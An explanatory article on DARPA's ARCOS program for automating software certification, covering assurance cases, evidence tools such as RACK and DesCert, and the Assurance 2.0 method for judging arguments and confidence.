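# DARPA's ARCOS program: automating the case that software is safe to use

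## Software certification and what ARCOS set out to change

Automated Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS) is a research program that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, opened in May 2019. It aimed to automate much of the work of showing that military software is safe and secure enough to use. DARPA paid companies and universities to build tools that produce evidence about a piece of software, organize that evidence, and assemble it into an argument that an official can check.

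The official's decision is called certification. *ARCOS*, DARPA's page on the program, defines it as a judgement by an authority that the risk of using a system is acceptable. Certified software may therefore still contain bugs, but the authority has judged that any remaining bugs are rare or harmless enough to accept.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is one way to support such a judgement. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some critical property in a given setting. When that property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The practice grew out of a series of serious accidents that began with the one at the Windscale nuclear site in the late 1950s, according to *Using Assurance Cases to Guide Verification and Validation of Research Software* (2024). *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a large case as a hierarchy in which the lowest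 claims rest on concrete evidence and each claim serves as evidence for the one above it, up to a single claim about the whole system.

*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), the report of an ARCOS project that generates evidence while software is being designed, works through the example of a room thermostat. The claim is that once the room's temperature is between Low and High, it stays there. The thermostat turns the heater on when the sensed temperature drops below Low + Δ, and off when it rises above High − Δ, where Δ is a safety margin.

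The argument for the lower limit runs as follows. The sensor may be wrong by up to ε degrees, so when the reading crosses Low + Δ the room may really be at Low + Δ − ε. The heater takes up to τ seconds to respond. If the room cools by at most ρ degrees per second, it can lose another ρτ degrees while it waits. So the room never drops below Low, provided that ρτ ≤ Δ − ε. (*DesCert* prints this condition with the inequality reversed and a stray Low in it, which is just the sort of slip that a reviewer has to catch.)

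Evidence then has to support each number. A calibration test would support ε, measurements of the room would support ρ, and τ needs a timing analysis. Shankar and colleagues suppose that the thermometer takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, the message takes another 0.1 seconds to arrive, and the controller runs every 0.5 seconds, for a total delay of 0.7 seconds. If the room cools by no more than 0.1 degrees per second and the sensor is accurate to 0.2 degrees, a margin of 0.5 degrees is more than enough. Someone also has to check that the code turns the heater on at the threshold.

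### Following a process or arguing for a property

Civil aviation mostly works differently. Regulators approve airliner software under guidance called DO-178C, in which Shankar and colleagues count around 71 objectives, such as tracing every requirement to code and to a test. How many objectives a developer must meet, and how strictly, depends on what would happen if the software failed. The levels run from A, where the effects would be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, where failure would not affect safety.

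A fixed list is useful because the developer and regulator both know when the work is done. Shankar and colleagues object that the listed activities relate to safety only indirectly. For example, a team can trace every requirement to a passing test even if one of the requirements is wrong.

Under Overarching Properties, an alternative basis for approving avionics, the developer must show that they captured the system's intent accurately, that the system is correct with respect to that intent, and that anything it does beyond the intent has no unacceptable effect on safety. For the thermostat, this would mean showing that staying between Low and High is what the occupants need, that the software achieves it, and that an extra feature such as a wireless port for updates does no harm. The developer chooses how to show these things. The two approaches can coexist, and a developer may use DO-178C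 evidence to argue for the three properties.

An argument can persuade people and still be wrong. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, 90 seconds after mid-air refuelling, and all fourteen people aboard died. Leaking fuel had touched a hot-air duct that ran dangerously close to a fuel tank. The manufacturer, BAE, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the investigation, concluded that a properly done safety case would have prevented the loss.

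Shankar and colleagues also conclude from the Nimrod that a more exhaustive case might not have helped. No evaluator has time to find every flaw in an argument that covers the full complexity of management, maintenance and design, and the Nimrod's case drew attention away from a simple requirement, that fuel and heat must not meet outside the engine. Shankar and colleagues want arguments in which mistakes are easy to spot, and they want engineers to avoid designs for which no such argument exists. That seems right, though the advice is easier to follow for a new design than for an aircraft that has been flying since 1969.

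### DARPA's diagnosis

Whether an authority works from a list or an argument, people read the evidence, and DARPA thought they could no longer keep up. DARPA's *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms* (2019), the statement that launched ARCOS, describes evaluators "combing through piles of documentation". Specialists cannot absorb it all, so their evaluations are shallow, incomplete or very late. The criteria are also often vague, and evaluators with different expertise, experience and biases interpret them differently, so verdicts vary from one evaluation to the next.

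DARPA also complained that evaluations of the parts could not be combined into an evaluation of the whole. When a component goes into a new system, evaluators examine it again, even if others have already approved it elsewhere. DARPA's proposed remedy was "compositional certification". Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Software Assurance* (2019) describes this as establishing that the individual components are secure and then making sure that they remain so in combination. The cost of evaluating a component would then be spread across every system that uses it.

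The thermostat shows why this is hard. Its case depends on the room cooling by at most ρ degrees per second. If someone installs the same device in a greenhouse that loses heat ten times as fast, the argument may fail even though the code is unchanged. An evaluation can be reused with a component only if it includes its assumptions in a form that a person or a tool can check against the new surroundings.

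The cost of current certification practice is hard to establish. GE Research (2022) said that re-certifying software after a modest code change can take up to a year and $5 million. But GE was leading a $10.5 million ARCOS project at the time, and its press release did not explain where the figure came from. Shankar and colleagues, also working under an ARCOS contract, call certification the most expensive part of developing safety-critical software but give no figure. DARPA's launch statement and program page include no data on how often evaluators disagree. DARPA's diagnosis is plausible, and people who have done certification work seem to share it, but it rests more on their experience than on data.

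DARPA had two reasons for thinking that machines could now help. The Department of Defense wanted its contractors to replace engineering documents with design models, which software can read. Several techniques had also matured. Assurance-case languages let people write an argument in machine-readable form, probabilistic model checking could quantify the uncertainty in a design, and Big Code analytics applied big-data methods to large bodies of software. According to FedTech's *DARPA Explores How to Automate Software Assurance Assessments* (2019), DARPA had spent several years on Big Code analytics in an earlier program, MUSE.

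### From HACMS through CASE to ARCOS

The closest predecessor of ARCOS was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA program that built software with formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification. Two related techniques come up throughout ARCOS. In model checking, a tool checks whether a model of the system can reach any state that breaks a stated rule. In static analysis, a tool inspects code for whole classes of error without running it.

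DARPA's *HACMS* recounts how researchers began with a hobbyist's quadcopter. They rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code and divided its mission computer into sealed partitions, after which a team of hired attackers could no longer break in. The next test was on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Its engineers were confident that it was secure, but the attackers quickly reached the flight-control computer. After the researchers reworked the software, the attackers spent six weeks trying to break in and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the partition that ran the camera, but they could not get out of it, even in a repeat test in flight with two pilots aboard.

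This is DARPA's account of its own program, but the tests were demanding, and in 2021 the agency let anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention try, also without success. The guarantee is limited, though. In Martin's slides, *Secure, Adaptable, Resilient, and Capable Systems (SARC)*, an attacker takes over an old, unproved application but cannot reach the encryption keys or any other component.

The success of HACMS had depended on a team of formal-methods researchers rewriting most of a vehicle's code, which was not practical for every defence project. Martin describes the purpose of its follow-up, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), as making the HACMS approach repeatable, scalable and more incremental. Engineers would first model a system's architecture and analyse the model for security. A chain of proofs would then connect the model to the running system, down to seL4, an operating-system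 kernel that itself comes with a proof. Old components could stay, isolated from the new ones.

But CASE was a way of designing systems, and an official still had to judge the result. For most military software, the official would have no chain of proofs, only test reports, simulation results and quality records of varying age. ARCOS took up that problem, treating proof as one kind of evidence among several. *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World* (Fisher, 2025), a talk by the director of the DARPA office that ran all three programs, sums up the purpose of ARCOS as "evidence-based software assurance".

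The idea of generating assurance cases automatically predates ARCOS. Gacek, Backes and colleagues, most of them at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, built a language for it, described in *Resolute* (2014). An engineer writes logical rules for what would support a claim, and the tool applies them to a model of the architecture, together with the results of any formal analyses, to generate the assurance case. The team worried that a design might change during development while its assurance case did not. A case generated from the model is easier to keep consistent with the design.

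### The program

DARPA issued the solicitation, HR001119S0057, on 10 May 2019 and asked for full proposals by 9 July. *Researchers ask industry for new test and measurement to determine system risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019), the most detailed press account, describes four technical areas (TAs). Teams in TA1 would generate evidence for new and old software. TA2 would curate it by devising one common representation for every kind of evidence and tracking where each item came from. TA3 would build assurance cases automatically and develop ways to check their logic and estimate how much confidence they deserve. TA4 would supply the test problems and measure everyone's progress. DARPA expected to make several awards each in TA1 and TA3, and one each in TA2 and TA4.

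A company that won TA4 could not work in any other area, because it would have been evaluating its own work on problems it had chosen itself.

DARPA planned two 18-month phases and a third lasting 12 months. The test problems were to get harder, starting with one module, then moving to several interacting modules, and finally to software on the scale of a real military system. For the first phase, TA4 provided material from an older version of Boeing's AH-64 Apache attack helicopter. Shankar and colleagues used its navigation software as a point of comparison when they chose their own case study.

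DARPA intended to keep human judgement in certification. The generated arguments had to convince a knowledgeable evaluator, and the tools were meant to help that person test them. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that, in the longer term, DARPA wanted an "app store" for military platforms, in which crews could add applications to suit a mission and the assurance would combine along with the software. This compositional certification was to be the first step towards continuous certification, which would constantly evaluate the risk of each mission.

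ARCOS contracts seem to have started in 2020, but the program's end date is less clear. SAM Daily's *Award Notice for Automated Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS)* (2021) records a contract with Siege Technologies dated 5 November 2020, and GE said in March 2022 that it was in its second year. If the program ran for four years, it would have ended in 2024. That fits with *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), in which the team behind the ARCOS project CLARISSA refers to the program in the past tense. DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), a set of slides from that November, includes ARCOS, but it also includes HACMS, which had finished long before. DARPA's program page gives no closing date.

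Ray Richards, who launched ARCOS, had also managed HACMS and CASE. According to a biography in HCSS's *Automated Rapid Certification of Software* (2019), he came to DARPA in January 2016 from the Rockwell Collins research centre that had produced *Resolute*, where he led a group working on automated analysis. He knew certification from the applicant's side. *Foundational and Translational Research and Development* (Richards, 2020) lists formal analyses he carried out to support the certification of a microprocessor and a real-time operating system.

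*ARCOS* (2022), a notice from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, shows that William "Brad" Martin was the project lead by May 2022. He had come on loan from the National Security Agency, where he spent nearly four decades. In 2025 he joined Galois, a software-assurance company that had worked on GE's ARCOS team, according to Galois' *Brad Martin*. DARPA's program page names no successor, and if the contracts did run out in 2024, there may have been nothing left to manage.

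## Producing and organising the evidence, and its uptake in defence

A log showing that 200 tests passed becomes evidence only when someone can say which claim it supports and trace its provenance: which version of the software the tests ran on, who or what ran them, and from which inputs. In GE (2022), David Archer, who led Galois's work on the ARCOS evidence database, explains that engineers can evaluate a program by testing it or analysing it formally, but can't check a data file in these ways. He therefore wanted to give users a measure of confidence based on where the data originated, who handled it and when it changed.

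A team can record more of this evidence if it starts while the software is still being designed, because it can save evidence at every step. If the software is already in service, someone has to recover the evidence, sometimes without the source code.

### Recovering evidence from existing software

GrammaTech, a company that makes program-analysis tools, won a four-year, $7.6 million ARCOS contract to produce evidence for older software, including components that exist only as binaries, the machine code that a compiler produces. GrammaTech (2020) planned tools that would generate and run tests, maintain the test suites, and explain why particular results cover the requirements and the code well enough. On its page for the resulting tool, A-CERT, GrammaTech argues that certification's reliance on source code makes it hard to reuse old and third-party software. Another advantage of evidence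 from the binary is that the binary is what actually runs. GrammaTech gives no figures for how well A-CERT worked.

STR, a defence research company, developed ARBITER under ARCOS, mainly as a tool for building assurance cases, and tried it on UPSat, an open-source satellite launched in April 2017. Reubenstein and Eakman (2024) report in *ARBITER & UPSAT* that much of the usual design documentation was missing, so the team had to reconstruct the architecture and requirements before it could make any assurance argument.

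The trial concentrated on the satellite's watchdog, a timer that resets the communications subsystem unless the software keeps refreshing it. The team made two claims: that the watchdog resets the subsystem a set time after it enters a degraded mode, and that it never does so in any other case. They ran the software in an emulator and logged its behaviour. With transmission disabled, the software refreshed the timer only 500 of the 514 times it should have. In the code, the routine exits before refreshing the timer if there is nothing to transmit, which probably explains the missed refreshes and means the watchdog could reset a healthy radio.

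However, the team first became suspicious while reading the code, not through the emulator. Only then did they add the second claim and collect the telemetry that exposed the fault. Reubenstein and Eakman maintain that their method would have found the fault anyway, given a model of what the designers intended. They may be right, but existing software often lacks such a model.

Lockheed Martin's CertGATE packages evidence as ready-made fragments of an assurance case, as Castillo-Effen (2022) describes in *Automated Evidence Generation for Continuous Certification*. CertGATE was probably an ARCOS project too. Arizona Board of Regents' *CertGATE* lists $1.16 million of DARPA funding for university work on the project from March 2020 to February 2024, which fits the program's planned four years. ARCOS may have had other evidence-generation teams.

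### Generating evidence during design: a drone's battery rule

DesCert, the project of SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington, took the other approach. Its case study was a new fail-safe monitor for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot. The monitor runs on a separate computer and checks for six problems: a low battery, loss of GPS, loss of contact with the ground station, and three ways of leaving the permitted airspace.

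Under the battery rule, the drone should return to its launch site when the charge falls to one threshold, and land at once when the charge falls below a lower one.

The team wrote the rule in CLEAR, a restricted form of English that software can analyse. While writing it, they noticed that a drone without GPS cannot find its way back, so they added a case in which the drone lands immediately if it has lost GPS and its charge is between the two thresholds. They also noticed that the three airspace breaches had equal priority, so the drone's response to two at once would have been unpredictable. People found these faults before any tool had analysed the result, because the notation forced them to be precise, which may be the most transferable lesson of the case study.

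Honeywell's Text2Test then checked the requirements for contradictions and gaps. Shankar and colleagues illustrate a contradiction with a microwave oven in which one requirement turns the heating on during cooking and another turns it off when the door is open. The two conflict if someone opens the door mid-cycle. Text2Test found no contradictions in the battery rules, but it reported a gap because no requirement specified a command for the drone when GPS was available and the battery was at 51%. This was a false alarm, because the requirements for normal flight were in another set that the tool was not examining. A reviewer still has to work that out, and a large system could produce many such warnings.

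Text2Test also generated tests, with the thresholds at 50% and 20%. Five of them show how it probes the boundaries:

| GPS | Battery | Expected state |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | 50.01% | Normal flight |
| Lost | 49.99% | Land immediately: low battery and no GPS |
| Available | 20.01% | Return to launch |
| Available | 20% | Return to launch |
| Available | 19.99% | Land immediately: battery critically low |

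If a programmer wrote "more than 20" where the requirement is "at least 20", the test at exactly 20% would catch the error. The 50.01% test is correct for the battery rules alone, but the complete monitor has a separate rule that makes the drone hover once GPS has been missing for three seconds. Engineers therefore cannot simply apply tests written for one set of requirements to the whole system.

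The tests covered 64.6% of what they should have, by Text2Test's own measure. Shankar and colleagues present the tests but no results from running them on the monitor's code.

Next, Text2Test translated the battery requirements into a model for Sally, SRI's model checker. Sally can prove that a property always holds by k-induction, which involves showing that the property holds for the first k steps and that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next. The team used Sally to verify that when the battery is below a threshold, the monitor is not in its normal state.

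This property is weak because a monitor that made the drone hover with an almost empty battery would satisfy it, since hovering is not the normal state either. A better property would be that below 20% charge the drone is landing or has landed. The proof is also about the requirements, so it would hold even if the programmers had implemented them wrongly.

The last step was to build the running monitor with Radler, an SRI tool that takes a description of a system's architecture and generates the code that connects its parts. Every 100 milliseconds, the monitor reads its latest messages, determines the drone's state and sends any commands. A second component, the gateway, passes messages between the monitor and the autopilot.

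SRI had used a proof assistant to establish timing guarantees for any system built this way. Suppose a message takes at most L milliseconds to arrive and the receiving component runs at least once every T milliseconds. In the worst case, the message arrives just after the component has read its inputs and has to wait for the next run. The component still processes it within L + T milliseconds of sending, unless a newer message has replaced it. T is 100 for the monitor, so if L were 1, as in the team's thermostat example, the monitor would process a low-battery reading within 101 milliseconds. The guarantee depends on the hardware keeping to the declared times, so Radler adds checks that flag late or outdated messages.

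However, the team examined only the monitor and not the gateway. The gateway must send the landing command over a protocol that does not guarantee delivery, so it may need to repeat the command until the autopilot acknowledges it. If it doesn't, the drone could keep flying until its battery is empty, even though the monitor worked correctly.

Shankar and colleagues report other limits of this first phase. Requirements and design took so much effort that they tried their source-code tools only on isolated examples. Nobody had certified that the translation from CLEAR to Sally preserves meaning, so a proof about the Sally model might not apply to the original requirements. Only one of their tools, HiLiTE, the Honeywell test generator behind Text2Test, had passed formal qualification, the process by which aviation authorities come to trust a tool's output. Qualifying the rest would have been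 extremely expensive. The team also tracked only some of the DO-178C objectives for levels C and D, well short of what is required for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

The team later extended its approach to security. In *Software Assurance*, Shankar and Bhatt describe records that link an attack to the vulnerability it exploits, the control that should block it, and the analysis showing that the control works. They also describe the Evidential Tool Bus, which stores each claim with the tool results and reasoning behind it. In *Continuous safety & security evidence generation, curation and assurance case construction* (2024), Shankar, Kim and colleagues propose using the bus to keep evidence up to date as the software changes.

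### RACK, the evidence database

Every tool reports its results in its own format. GE's ARCOS team, which included Galois and Guardtime Federal, built the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK) to bring these results together. Its documentation, ge-high-assurance's *RACK*, describes it as "a semantic triplestore backed by an ontology". A triplestore holds facts as statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "test 12 verifies battery requirement 1". The ontology is a shared vocabulary that defines the kinds of thing that can appear in these statements, such as requirements, tests and hazards, and the relations that can hold between them.

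For provenance, RACK builds on PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that distinguishes entities (such as a version of a file), activities and agents (people or tools). In the drone example, a run of Text2Test is an activity that used the battery requirements and generated the Sally model. A run of Sally then used that model and generated a result. If someone raises the landing threshold from 20% to 25%, an evaluator can follow these links from the requirement to see which models, tests and results need redoing.

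Agreeing on a vocabulary was difficult. The DesCert team found that RACK's basic ontology lacked classes for many things they needed to describe, such as tool use, so they added their own. Other teams could do the same, but an evaluator who does not know about an addition may write queries that miss it.

RACK can check that data meets the ontology's constraints, according to Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*. For example, a constraint might require every test result to identify its test. Evaluators can also search for gaps, such as requirements with no passing test. They would retrieve all the requirements, follow the links from each one to its tests and their results, and keep the requirements that have no passing result.

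*Assurance Cases as Knowledge Graphs* (Castillo-Effen, 2024) gives an example of a similar search in CertGATE's query language. The claim "The system is secure" rests on two subclaims, that the system uses strong encryption and that it has passed all its security tests. Only the subclaim about tests has evidence. One query checks whether every subclaim has evidence and returns "False". Another looks for subclaims with the status "undeveloped" and returns the one about encryption. But if someone attached an irrelevant document to that subclaim and changed its status, neither query would detect the problem.

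GE and Guardtime Federal explored cryptographic methods for protecting the integrity of evidence files. These methods can reveal that someone has altered a file, but not that the result in it was false to begin with.

A sample record from DesCert shows how evidence can mislead without being falsified. It covers a run of Randoop, an automatic test generator, on a small Java program, and lists 885 tests, none of which revealed an error. But one of the recorded settings stops Randoop from outputting tests that reveal errors, so it may have found errors that the record doesn't show. The 885 are regression tests, which Randoop creates by recording what the code currently does, so they would pass even if the code were wrong. Someone who read the settings would know to question the result, but a search for failures would not reveal the problem.

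RACK also cannot list a requirement nobody has written. Until STR's team added the claim that the watchdog never resets a healthy radio, no query could report it as untested.

Provenance is better at exposing evidence that only looks independent. For example, Text2Test derives both the battery tests and the Sally proof from the same internal model of the requirements. If Text2Test misinterprets a requirement, the tests and the proof may both confirm the wrong behaviour. The links in RACK would at least show an evaluator that both depend on Text2Test.

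### Test results and uptake

TA4, the evaluation team, was to test the tools first on the Apache navigation software. Shankar and colleagues prepared a copy of their system for "the Boeing/TA4 Evaluation", which suggests that Boeing helped run it. They also report that TA4 teams built prototype assurance cases from the drone evidence. But neither they nor the program announcements from GE and Vanderbilt University give scores, so it is unclear how the tools performed on the Apache software.

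The evidence for faster certification is also thin. GE gives figures for re-certifying a modest change by current methods, but there are none for the same job done with ARCOS tools. The closest thing to a measured saving comes from Lockheed Martin, which introduced a tool called ArcCert under DARPA's auspices. Traub reports in *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* that pilot projects have used it for certification under DO-178 and the US military's airworthiness criteria, and that users say they spend less time and effort. He gives no figures. He does not name ARCOS either, but a connection is likely because his co-presenter is Castillo-Effen of CertGATE. Traub has spent 25 years approving software on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, but he is describing his own employer's product.

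Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announces a public website where anyone can try ARCOS simulators, verification tools and software for building assurance cases. The site includes RACK, with a tutorial, and Vanderbilt's open-source prototype, Continuous Assurance-Integrated Development (CAID). Vanderbilt's *CAID tool framework available* explains that CAID tracks dependencies between code, models, tests and assurance cases. This addresses what Castillo-Effen calls "assurance rot", in which an assurance case goes out of date as the system changes. The portal makes the tools easier to adopt, but it does not show that defence programs have adopted them.

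The Senate Armed Services Committee directed the Pentagon to produce a strategy for moving DARPA's formal-methods research into production. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a set of Pentagon slides from 11 May, presents a draft scale of five assurance levels that programs could move up as their needs and budgets allow. At level 1, a contractor delivers an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture. Level 2 adds descriptions of the valid inputs at every interface, and level 3 adds a certificate that the code is free of memory errors. Level 4 requires models and proofs of stated properties. Level 5 requires full specifications of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against defined threats.

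Shull lists ARCOS as a source of technology for levels 1 and 5 without saying which tools he means. Level 1 is plausible, since several ARCOS teams worked on extracting or describing architectures. Level 5 is much more ambitious than anything DesCert had shown by 2022. DesCert's Sally proofs would fit better at level 4, where ARCOS is not listed. Later ARCOS work may justify the higher placing, but the slides are marked "pre-decisional" and the ladder is still a proposal.

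The slides also mention more than 20 successful transitions to defence acquisition programs, but that figure covers all of DARPA's formal-methods work. The Pentagon is still working out how to measure whether these methods are worth their cost compared with other ways of securing software. DARPA is running pilot projects from 2025 to 2028 to collect data on this.

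## Judging the argument: Assurance 2.0 and the CLARISSA tools

RACK can help an evaluator trace a test result back to the software version and the requirement it concerns. The ARCOS project CLARISSA addressed the separate problem of judging whether the argument based on that result is any good. Honeywell led the project, with SRI, the University of Texas at Dallas and Adelard, a London company that specialises in safety cases.

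The team used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of SRI devised. Bloomfield had worked on assessing the software that protects nuclear reactors, and Rushby had helped to develop tools for mechanised proof. ARCOS did not pay for the original idea. In their manifesto for the method, *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) acknowledge funding from Adelard and SRI and mention ARCOS only as one place where they planned to try it. DARPA then paid for the tools and for the reports that worked out the details.

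### Five kinds of step

In many assurance cases, engineers can connect claims however they like, and reviewers have to work out what each connection means. Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step, called blocks:

| Block | How it supports a claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The software is correct" becomes "the software satisfies its requirements" |
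| Substitution | Moves from one property or object to a related one | Thorough test coverage supports "the code contains no unintended functions" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | A system is safe if each of its hazards is under control |
| Calculation | Works out one quantity from others | A database's average response time follows from how often the data is in fast memory and how long it takes to fetch otherwise |
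| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what someone measured | A test report supports "the tests achieved this coverage" |

The last block covers only the measurement. A separate step, usually a substitution, is needed to justify what the measurement is taken to mean. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) illustrates why with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the count covered only planes that had made it back, it was evidence that a plane could survive heavy damage to its fuselage, not that the fuselage most needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour where there were no holes, because planes hit there had not returned.

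Some arguments recur in many assurance cases. *CLARISSA*, by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how the team packages them as theories, which are reusable pieces of argument with blanks to fill in. In one theory, the top claim is that a given tool has shown, by static analysis, that a given piece of code has a given property. The theory also lists the evidence its users must supply. Experts could examine a theory once, and evaluators would then only need to check that it suits their case. That could save a lot of work, although a mistake in a theory would spread to every case that used it.

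### Does the conclusion have to follow?

The most contentious rule in Assurance 2.0 is that subclaims must entail their parent claim, meaning that if all the subclaims are true, the parent must be true too.

Ordinary safety arguments are rarely like that. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Michael Holloway of NASA, in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Tim has met all the legal requirements, has never had an accident, is known for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. All of this could be true and Tim could still be a dangerous driver. Such an argument is inductive, meaning that its premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A rule requiring entailment seems either to forbid this kind of reasoning or to encourage engineers to claim more certainty than they have.

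Bloomfield and Rushby reply that every inductive step "harbors an anonymous doubt". If the subclaims S do not entail the claim C, there must be a missing condition M that, together with S, would entail C. M is also where the argument could fail, so they want engineers to write it down. It usually becomes a side-claim, an extra subclaim that closes the gap. When a step splits "the system is safe" into one subclaim for each hazard, the side-claim is that the engineers have found all the hazards and considered them in combination. In Tim's case, the side-claim would be that these four facts are enough to make a young man a safe driver. Research on young drivers could then support or undermine it.

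This does not make the conclusion certain. The best evidence that engineers have found every hazard is that competent people searched with a good method, and such people still miss things. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this. They ask for reasonable or plausible premises, and they tolerate an inductive step if nobody can close the gap and the doubt is recorded. The rule therefore moves the induction into the side-claims and the evidence, where reviewers can see it. That seems an improvement, because a written sentence is easier to challenge than an unstated assumption, but reviewers may still accept the sentence without questioning it.

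### Weighing the evidence

The natural way to judge evidence E for a claim C is to ask how confident an expert is in C after seeing E, which is written P(C|E). The trouble is that the expert may have been just as confident beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which show how much the evidence itself contributed. They draw on several, including one from the economist John Maynard Keynes and one from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good:

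- Keynes: log [P(C|E) / P(C)]
- Good: log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

Keynes's measure compares confidence in the claim before and after seeing the evidence. Good's measure compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false.

Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that a drone's battery monitor has no serious bugs. The monitor then passes some easy tests, which it had an 80% chance of passing whether or not it had serious bugs. By Bayes' rule, the engineer's confidence is now (0.95 × 0.8) / (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.8), which is still 95%. Both measures equal log 1, or zero. Someone who looked only at the 95% might think that it came from the tests.

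The manifesto has a more realistic example, in which a team needs to show that its test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test's output is correct, is reliable. The team's evidence is that the oracle worked well on the previous version of the system. But the requirements have changed a little since then, and the old results don't show how the oracle handles the changed ones. Unless the team has further evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby give these results zero weight.

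They also use the measures to argue for varied evidence. After a long run of successful tests, another success is expected, so it adds little. Static analysis might add more, because its result is harder to predict from the tests.

But the measures can disagree. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that a rise in confidence from 50% to 90% scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure, which they call "rather lukewarm". Suppose the engineer who was already 95% sure sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true. Good's measure gives 2, a strong result, but Keynes's gives only 0.02 because confidence cannot rise above 100%. The measures disagree here even though the evidence is strong, contrary to what Bloomfield and Rushby expect. A fixed threshold on Keynes's measure would therefore reject excellent evidence for anything that people already believed.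 This matters less if assessors use the measures informally, as Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend, to prompt questions such as "would we have seen this anyway?"

### Adding up the doubts

Once people have judged an argument sound, CLARISSA can estimate how much confidence it deserves. The team prefers the sum-of-doubts method, where doubt is 1 minus confidence.

The method relies on entailment. If the subclaims and side-claim together guarantee the parent, the parent can be false only if at least one of them is false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So, for subclaims S₁ to Sₙ and side-claim W:

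P(parent false) ≤ P(S₁ false) + … + P(Sₙ false) + P(W false)

If the doubts about three subclaims are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, and the doubt about the side-claim is 1%, the doubt about the parent is at most 4.5%. This holds even if a single flaw could make several claims false together. Multiplying the four confidences gives a slightly lower doubt, about 4.4%, but is valid only if the claims are independent.

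Doubts add up quickly in a large case. If each step has three subclaims and a side-claim, and every claim at the bottom carries a doubt of 1%, the doubt is 4% one level up, then 16%, then 64%. At the fourth level the upper limit on doubt passes 100%, so it is useless. Removing evidence can also make a case look stronger. For example, deleting the subclaim with the 2% doubt lowers the total from 4.5% to 2.5%.

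Patrick Graydon and Holloway, both of NASA, had already criticised this whole approach. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in an assurance case and published their findings in 2017. By altering the proposals' own examples, they showed that all 12 could produce implausible results.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods went wrong by using a single number to judge both whether an argument holds together and how strongly the evidence supports it. In Assurance 2.0, people judge the logic first, and the calculation applies only to arguments that pass. Deleting the subclaim would make the argument fail before the calculation, unless the subclaim was redundant, because the remaining claims would no longer entail the parent. But in 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby were still planning to try Graydon and Holloway's examples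 on their own method. The inputs are also expert guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute results. They mainly want to compare parts of a case and see where more work would help.

Bloomfield and Rushby would like a reliable number for confidence for one purpose, which is to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. An airliner should have no more than about one such failure in a billion hours of flight, and testing a single system for that long would take around 115,000 years. They argue that confidence from the assurance case can make up for the missing testing. If the probability that the software has no critical faults is p, the probability that it completes any number of flights without a critical failure is at least p, because software without such faults never fails in that way. They combine this with experience from test flights, and then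 from the first months of service, to justify each further period of flying.

The calculation is useful only if p is above 0.9. The sum of doubts may not give a value that high for a large case, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect the final decision to rest on a person's overall judgement.

### Defeaters

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. Critics of safety cases regard this confirmation bias as a serious weakness, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod disaster on it. Stricter logic does not solve the problem, because a biased team can still write a well-structured argument.

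Assurance 2.0 asks developers and reviewers to challenge the assurance case as they work on it. They record each specific objection as a defeater, which points to the claim, argument or evidence it disputes and can have its own supporting argument.

Varadarajan and colleagues illustrate this with an electric light. The claim "the light is OK" rests on three subclaims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and on a side-claim that nothing else matters. Someone attaches a defeater to the side-claim, objecting that there are missing cases. Soon the bulb might wear out, the switch might wear out, or the wiring might fail. Any one of these would sustain the objection, so the light's defenders have to refute all three. Against the first, they argue that the bulb has a long life because it is an LED labelled for 10,000 hours. A sceptic could challenge that in turn, since the label is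 only the manufacturer's own statement.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out how a defeater should affect the rest of the case. A claim can be true, false or unsupported. While an ordinary defeater stands or has not been investigated, the claim it affects is unsupported, and so is every claim above that one, up to the top. The claims do not become false, because a flaw in the argument for a system's safety does not prove that the system is dangerous.

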